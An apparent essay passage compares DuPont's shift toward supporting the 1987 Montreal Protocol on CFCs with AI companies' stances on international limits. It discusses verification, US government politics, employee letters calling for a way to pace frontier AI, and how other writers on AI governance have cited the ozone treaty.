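Checking compliance would still be harder than it was for CFCs. According to Jehn, levels of some banned ozone-depleting substances began to creep up in the mid-2010s but were mostly falling again by 2020. Scientists can detect such emissions because the gases collect in the air. A secret training run leaves fainter traces, such as a data center's power lines or purchases of chips, and governments may bar inspectors from military sites.

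### Support from the US government

The United States entered the 1987 negotiations seeking to cut CFCs by as much as 95%, so DuPont's own government was pressing other countries to restrict the company's product. The U.S. administration in 2026 has been less consistent about AI. It has restricted some models but has also accused developers of asking for rules to keep competitors out.

Reagan's officials also disagreed about limiting CFCs, so the contrast with 1987 is smaller than it looks. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, describes "serious doubts" about the State Department and EPA's position among officials at the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments and the White House budget office. In early 1987 these skeptics tried to reopen debate over the scientific and economic case for limits. Interior Secretary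 Donald Hodel suggested encouraging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as a possible alternative to restricting CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. A State Department memo from that year warned that West Germany and Japan had begun to ask whether the United States was changing its position.

But supporters of a treaty could point to a legal threat that would remain even if they lost the argument inside the administration. Environmentalists had won a court order requiring the EPA to publish, by 1 December 1987, a proposed decision on whether the country needed further limits on CFCs, and the Clean Air Act set a low bar for requiring them. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a treaty that would promptly cut production by at least half, and bills in both chambers would have imposed cuts of up to 95% on American producers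 alone. The White House paper said one aim of a treaty was to spare American industry the disadvantages of acting alone.

U.S. officials were planning around the threat of stricter domestic rules, which strengthens the explanation that DuPont moved to avoid them. But this weakens the prediction for AI, because no federal law obliges an agency to limit frontier models and no court has set a deadline. Developers can therefore hope that a friendlier official will prevail in the next policy dispute. They have more to fear from the states and from Congress becoming more willing to regulate.

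Reagan eventually approved the treaty aims over protests from Cabinet members. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan was "supportive" on the environment, especially once it was clear that businesses supported a treaty and that alternatives to CFCs would have a market. So DuPont's reversal in 1986 probably helped win the government support that later made strict limits possible. AI developers could have a similar effect on a divided administration, but only if officials believe them, and Trump and Sacks have publicly questioned their motives.

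### Who raised the alarm

The first warnings about CFCs came from university chemists rather than DuPont, whereas many of the earliest prominent warnings about AI came from people who built the technology. In May 2023, before most governments had any rules for advanced AI, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Finke notes that leading figures in Chinese AI signed it too.

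On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI later if it advanced faster than people could manage, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

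The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. It did not call for government review of models, so Zhao could sign it without contradicting Zuckerberg, who opposes such review. DuPont's change of position began with two employees, Steed and McFarland, whereas hundreds of employees at the AI companies have put their concern on record. Ignoring them may hurt a company that depends on them.

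This difference weakens the evidence explanation in one respect. DuPont's admission that CFCs were dangerous was informative because the company had denied it for years. When Anthropic or OpenAI warns about AI, it is repeating what its leaders have long believed, so we learn little from the warning about whether new evidence has changed the company's position.

The leaders did change their minds about what to do, however. Amodei writes that the idea of slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By September 2026 he thought that models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that more time to study them could greatly reduce the risk. DuPont reversed itself when it accepted that the harm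 was serious. Amodei had never denied the danger, and he changed his mind about pace partly because he had come to think that researchers could use the extra time.

### How writers on AI have used the Montreal Protocol

Writers on AI governance have cited the Montreal Protocol for several purposes, but they have mostly not discussed why the industry agreed to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs to explain externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. The makers and buyers of refrigerators damaged the ozone layer for everyone, and the paper argues that AI could similarly harm the environment through data centers' energy use.

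Hausenloy and colleagues treat the shift from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for replacing a dangerous technology with a safer one. Their plan would allow only one international institution to build advanced AI. This would end every existing developer's most valuable work, so the plan would need either the developers' consent or a way to overcome their resistance, but the paper does not discuss why DuPont switched.

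Grey and Segerie pay more attention to the conditions that made the treaty possible, including scientific agreement, available alternatives and money for poorer countries. They also list ways in which AI differs, but don't include the companies' motives. Finke examines only the treaty's exit rules. He compares the treaty with agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate, and finds that none specifies what conditions would end the whole agreement.

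In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dlal calls ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading precedent for AI, because a few companies made CFCs in a few plants and could easily replace the chemicals. A commenter replied that governments still had to cooperate, and that a few companies, all in one country, also control frontier AI.

Dlal is partly right about replacing CFCs. In 1987 the EPA estimated that users could cut their consumption by about 30%, weighted by damage to ozone, for less than 15 cents a kilogram. But the remaining cuts looked much harder. Dugoua argues that companies accepted the treaty because they expected the costs to be low, and that the research it prompted then lowered costs enough for governments to agree on stricter limits. If she is right, replacing CFCs became easy partly because governments had already agreed to limit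 them.

A modest first limit on AI could have a similar effect if it led companies to find cheaper ways to make models safe. It could also fail to do so, because AI researchers do not yet know which methods will control much more capable systems, whereas chemists knew which molecules to investigate.

Barnett doesn't use the CFC case, but he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain a great deal from it. A forecast that DuPont would lobby against limits on CFCs would have been right in 1980 and wrong by 1986, so a plan for an AI treaty needs to explain what could change a company's position.
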